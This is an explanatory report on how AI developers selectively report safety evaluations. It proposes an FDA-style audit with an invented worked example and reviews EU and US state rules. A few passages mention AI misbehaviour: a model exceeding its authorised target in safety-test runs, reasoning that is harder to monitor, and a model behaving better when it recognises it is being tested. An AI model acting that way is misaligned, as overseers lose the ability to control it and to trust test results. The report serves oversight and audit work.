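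The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and left out the scores of human experts, which made the model look less dangerous. When Reed's group added those scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is less exact.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which takes judgement to apply, though they sent their ratings to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were more detailed than most, so other developers probably disclosed less. The three models are now old, and Reed's group thought reporting was improving.

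Reuel and colleagues' database covers far more results in less depth. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

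Only 1.8% of all the pairs had results from more than one party. Of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 (52%) differed by more than 5%. Chance could explain some of these differences, especially on short tests, and a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. But a reader who sees only the developer's figure should be cautious about small leads over a competitor.

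Readers also may not know how a developer is connected to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and that the partners did not disclose the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 results. OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the benchmark was only verbal.

These studies measure how much detail developers left out about the results they published. They can't count the results developers didn't publish, and a system card could meet every STREAM criterion for the tests it reports while omitting others. Without a complete set of evaluations, nobody can calculate the rate of selective reporting or an AI equivalent of the 94% and 51% figures for antidepressants. Singh's group came closest for one leaderboard, but they had only a count of Meta's private models, not the scores.

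### Unfavourable results and outside checks

Developers do publish findings that count against their models. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch. It had also told METR about internal incidents involving Sol, and METR found the disclosure reassuring.

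Developers can publish some unfavourable results with little harm to themselves. OpenAI reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new safety test. The same announcement gave Astra's figure as 0%, so the comparison favoured Astra. The lower score on Humanity's Last Exam and the decline in monitorability offered no such benefit, which makes them better evidence of openness. Readers still can't tell from them how many other unfavourable results exist, just as they couldn't tell from the few antidepressant trials that journals reported as failures how many others had failed.

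Outsiders can often repeat AI evaluations, which is a large advantage over drug trials. Anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it, while repeating an antidepressant trial takes hundreds of patients. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. In Reiter's view, the company had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other models meaningless.

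Outsiders can't repeat tests on versions that a developer never released, or on benchmarks that it keeps private. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products. An ordinary customer can't check that score, because the public version refuses to write the attacks the benchmark requires. Several of Astra's alignment results come from internal tests that no outsider can run.

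A successful rerun of a public test can also be misleading if the model has already seen the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly available base models, which developers train further into assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. An outsider who ran the original benchmark on one of these models would get the inflated score again.

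## Auditing an AI developer's published evaluations against a complete record

An auditor with an AI developer's list of planned tests and all the results could check a system card much as Turner's group checked journal articles.

### The procedure

1. Before testing a model, the developer gives an outside body a dated list of the evaluations it plans to run.
2. For each evaluation, the list fixes the model version, the harness, the metric, the number of runs and the threshold for a favourable result.
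3. After testing, the auditor obtains the results and full logs of every evaluation on the list, with a reason for any that the developer didn't run.
4. The auditor recalculates each result from the logs by the planned method and decides whether it met the threshold, before reading the system card.
5. The auditor looks for each evaluation in the system card and takes the first result reported for it as the main one.
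6. The auditor sorts the evaluations into three groups: the published result agrees with the record, it conflicts with the record, or there is no published result.
7. The auditor subtracts the average score in the full record from the average in the system card. The difference is the inflation.

The list also has to specify, for each test, whether a high or a low score is favourable. The auditor should calculate inflation separately for the two kinds of test, or errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

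Fixing the number of runs matters because a developer could otherwise repeat a test until the model passes. If the threshold is 90% and the model's true success rate is 88%, the model would pass a 200-task test by luck about 23% of the time. If the developer can report the best of five independent runs, that chance rises to about 72%. Reruns on the same tasks usually vary less than independent runs, but the bias is always in the developer's favour.

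Matching should be easier than it was for antidepressants, where Turner's group had to rely on doses, patient numbers and investigators' names. The developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the logs and the release have the same hash, the developer tested the model it released.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer lists 40 safety evaluations of a new model in advance. Each measures the share of tasks on which the model behaves as intended, and the passing threshold is 90%. The model passes 22 evaluations and fails 18 under the planned methods. The system card reports 30 of the 40.

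| Result by the planned method | Evaluations | Published, agrees | Published as passed, conflicts | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 22 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed | 18 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| All | 40 | 24 | 6 | 10 |

In four of the six conflicting evaluations, the developer switched harnesses after seeing the first results. In the other two, it gave the model four attempts at each task when the plan allowed one. The system card shows 27 passes in 30 evaluations (90%), while the complete record shows 22 in 40 (55%).

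The auditor then compares the average scores.

| Group | Evaluations | Average score in the record | Average score in the system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, published | 21 | 94% | 94% |
| Passed, not published | 1 | 92% | None |
| Missed, published as missed | 3 | 84% | 84% |
| Missed, published as passed | 6 | 82% | 93% |
| Missed, not published | 9 | 78% | None |

The average is 87.8% for all 40 evaluations in the record and 92.8% for the 30 in the system card, which inflates the average by 5.0 percentage points. In the record, those 30 evaluations average 90.6%, so leaving out ten evaluations added 2.8 points and altering six results added 2.2. The model misbehaves on 12.2% of tasks, about 1.7 times the 7.2% that the system card implies.

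The auditor can also test whether the omissions depended on the results. If the developer had omitted ten of the 40 evaluations at random, the chance that at most one of those ten was a pass would be about 13 in 10,000.

How much of this an auditor could find out depends on which documents the developer hands over.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| System card only | 27 of 30 evaluations passed (90%) |
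| System card and the names of the planned evaluations | Between 27 and 37 of 40 passed (68% to 93%) |
| System card and the full plans | Between 21 and 37 of 40 passed (53% to 93%) |
| System card, plans, results and logs | 22 of 40 passed (55%) |

The true figure of 55% falls outside the range in the second row because an auditor who has only the names must accept the six altered results as reported. With the full plans, the auditor can tell that those six used the wrong settings, but not what the results would have been with the right ones.

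An auditor with only the system card would have little reason to be suspicious. The 94% success rate for antidepressant trials was implausible given the strength of the drugs and the size of the trials. There is no similar way to judge a model's pass rate, and a well-behaved model might really pass 90% of its safety tests. The auditor could rerun any public tests on the released model. If 12 of the 30 published evaluations used public tests and two of those 12 were among the altered ones, reruns could expose those two but would reveal nothing about the ten evaluations the developer left out.

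### What the European Union receives

By the end of 2026, the record most like an FDA file was the one developers send to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

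Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text of the Code. A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market, though it can get up to 15 extra business days if it sends an interim report. The report must include all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and how scores compare between model versions and settings. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

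In the invented example, the developer would find it hard to argue that nine missed safety thresholds were irrelevant to risk, so the AI Office should receive most of the 40 results. But the developer decides what is relevant and submits its report after the results are in. To be sure that no results were missing, the Office would also need a list of planned tests dated before testing began. The Code does require each company to settle a safety framework at least two weeks before release, with a high-level description of its planned assessments and of the points in development that trigger lighter tests. That description could show that an entire category of tests was missing, but it is unlikely to specify the harness or the number of attempts.

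Five samples per evaluation is also far less data than the FDA's statisticians get. The samples would help the Office understand what a test involved, but it couldn't recalculate a score from them. The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years and provide it on request.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish a summary of the model report only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. An outside researcher therefore could not repeat Turner's comparison, but the AI Office could do it and publish the totals.

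It's unclear how thoroughly the Office checks these reports. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that European regulators still relied on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement. That changed on 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. These include the power to demand information, access models and recall them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

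The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, and an EU commissioner reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The Office has begun to use its powers, but the requests don't show that it has compared any developer's system card with that developer's internal results.

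### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| State law | What the developer files or publishes | When | Who can see it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and their results | By the time of release | The public, with redactions | Since January 2026 |
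| California, SB 53 | Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Usually every three months | State officials only | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Summary of risk assessments and their results | By the time of release | The public | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditor's report on compliance | Every year | The public, with redactions | From January 2028 |

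California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires summaries (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the state doesn't receive the results of each test. The bill doesn't require a developer to list its evaluations in advance or hand over logs. A system card that contains the required summaries is enough to comply.

The law does give developers' promises some force. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its danger thresholds, and must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if a developer promised in its framework to register its safety evaluations and report them all, it would be legally bound to do so until it changed the framework, and the change would be public. The law also forbids materially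 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. In the invented example, the state's attorney general might argue that the six altered results were misleading, but would first have to discover them.

New York's final law closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. An earlier version of New York's law went further, requiring an annual independent audit and giving state officials access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). After last-minute negotiations, lawmakers gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute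 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The office can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it might ask for more detailed records than the law specifies.

Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

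The audit checks whether the developer complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. It is not explicitly a comparison of published and unpublished results, but the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably conclude that checking compliance with this ban means comparing the summaries with the underlying tests. A cautious auditor might check only that the developer had published every required document. The first reports, which can't appear before 2028, will show which reading auditors prefer.

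Turner's colleagues obtained the older FDA reviews through freedom of information requests, but Illinois's freedom of information law will not apply to the unredacted audit report or the auditor's working papers, even if state officials hold copies. California has a similar exemption for the quarterly summaries. Its legislature reasoned that risk assessments could contain information that threatens public safety, which is plausible for a test of weapons knowledge but less so for the number of tests a company ran.

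### Voluntary commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders a closer view than any of these laws requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator inside a company could notice a test that staff abandon halfway, which might never appear in a filing. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish what they saw, but a developer may want to approve their reports, as METR's agreement with OpenAI shows.

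Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor appointed under it could carry out the full procedure if the company agreed.

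### Where the comparison with the FDA fails

A drug company gives the FDA its protocols and data because it can't sell the drug without approval. No American agency has to approve an AI model before release, so a developer has less to lose by keeping a poor record. A developer could also respond to an audit by dropping tests that might embarrass it, whereas a drug company has to risk failed trials to get the successful ones it needs.

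Fines and the EU's power to recall a model can partly substitute for approval, but only if regulators use them, and the FDA's record on unreported trials shows that regulators may not. In 2004, medical journal editors refused to publish unregistered trials. Leaderboard operators could likewise refuse to list a model unless its developer had registered the tests in advance. To keep developers from testing less, an outside body could set a minimum list of evaluations, and the audit would report any that a developer skipped.

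Antidepressant trials mostly measure success with a few depression scales, but AI evaluations have no agreed outcomes. Developers often invent a test for one model and drop it for the next, and there may be no accepted score at which a model is considered dangerous. A developer that sets its own threshold can choose an easy one. Registration can't prevent that, but it stops the developer from lowering the threshold after a bad result. Turner's group defended the FDA's primary outcomes on similar grounds. Readers can also criticise an easy threshold once it is public.

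The number of tests is a more practical difficulty. A drug company might run seven trials of an antidepressant over several years, while an AI team may run thousands of quick tests in a few months, many of them to find bugs in the test itself. Registering every test would be a burden, and the failures would often mean nothing. Developers could instead register only the evaluations that support a safety claim. A developer that claims in a system card that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, for example, would need to have registered the tests behind that claim.

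That creates a loophole, because the developer could try a test informally, see a bad result and never register it. The developer's computers log jobs automatically, so the auditor could look for such cases by checking a sample of the logs. If a developer ran 5,000 tests and concealed 50 that bore on its safety claims, a random sample of 300 test logs would include at least one of the 50 about 95% of the time. The developer would have to provide the complete logs, and the auditor would still have to recognise the concealed test as relevant.

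Informal testing can also help a developer choose a flattering harness before it registers anything. The remedy is to hold some tasks back. With 400 tasks, the developer could compare harnesses on 200, register the one it prefers, then run it once on the other 200. Luck that favoured a harness on the first half wouldn't carry over to the second. This works only if the developer hasn't seen the second half and the model wasn't trained on it, which is hard to guarantee for public benchmarks.

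Unlike a drug's molecule, an AI model may change during testing, because a developer may train it further to fix a problem that a failed safety test revealed. It would be unfair to count that failure against the released version, and misleading to claim credit for a test that only an earlier version passed. The auditor could record results by version and require the developer to repeat the most important evaluations on the final version. The EU's Code already addresses part of this problem by requiring a company to update its model report before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its earlier safety case.

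An AI audit would be easier in one respect, because complete logs include each answer the model gave, whereas a depression score depends on an interview that nobody can repeat. But like Turner's method, the audit would miss errors that appear in both sources. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the record and the system card will contain the same misleading score.

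### Results too dangerous to publish

A drug trial's results rarely help anyone cause harm, but a detailed account of how a model solved a problem in weapons design might. Developers also have trade secrets, and publishing test questions can spoil them for future use. These are good reasons to withhold the content of some evaluations, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of evaluations.

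An auditor could therefore publish counts of evaluations without revealing their content. In the invented example, the public would learn that the developer had planned 40 evaluations and reported 30, that six of the reported results conflicted with the record, and that 22 of the 40 had passed. These counts would not help an attacker much. The auditor would have to group evaluations by broad subject, because the count for a category with only one evaluation would reveal that evaluation's result.

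The developer can also prove the date of its plan without revealing the plan. It publishes a hash of the document before testing starts and gives the document to the auditor afterwards. The auditor computes the hash again, and if the two hashes match, nobody has changed the plan. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that suits its results, so the register should accept one plan per model and show every amendment.

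Illinois's law contains rules that would suit such an audit. Developers can require auditors to work on site and can restrict note-taking and copying, and they must describe and justify what they redact from published documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't copy a log may struggle to prove a disputed conclusion later.

### Proposals for registering AI evaluations, and the objections

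*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Such an agency would have the missing power to withhold approval, but creating it is a far larger step than keeping a register of tests, which requires no official judgement that a model is safe.

Other researchers have proposed preregistration without an agency. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up questions for language-processing researchers to answer before different kinds of study, and argued for Registered Reports in the field. Their proposal was for academic work. The STREAM standard is more relevant to developers' own safety tests, since it covers whether the developer set out in advance what result would change its conclusion.

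*A two-sided discussion of preregistration of NLP research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against as a dialogue. One objection is that researchers could write the plan after seeing the results. This is a serious problem for AI, where a test can take minutes, so an auditor would need the logs as well as the plan. Another objection is that preregistration might favour testing safe, well-defined hypotheses over exploration. This matters less for a safety audit, because developers could explore as much as they liked and register only the tests they intended to rely on.

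Staffing may be a harder problem. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and offer higher pay to attract technical specialists. An understaffed unit could still count planned and published evaluations, which is mostly clerical work, but recalculating scores from logs would take skilled people away from other investigations.

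In the United States, the main opposition has been to state regulation as such. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. There was little disagreement within the state. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow different rules in different states, and a single national register would address that complaint better than three state ones. The Illinois law partly allows for this, since a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent, as long as that standard also requires independent audits.
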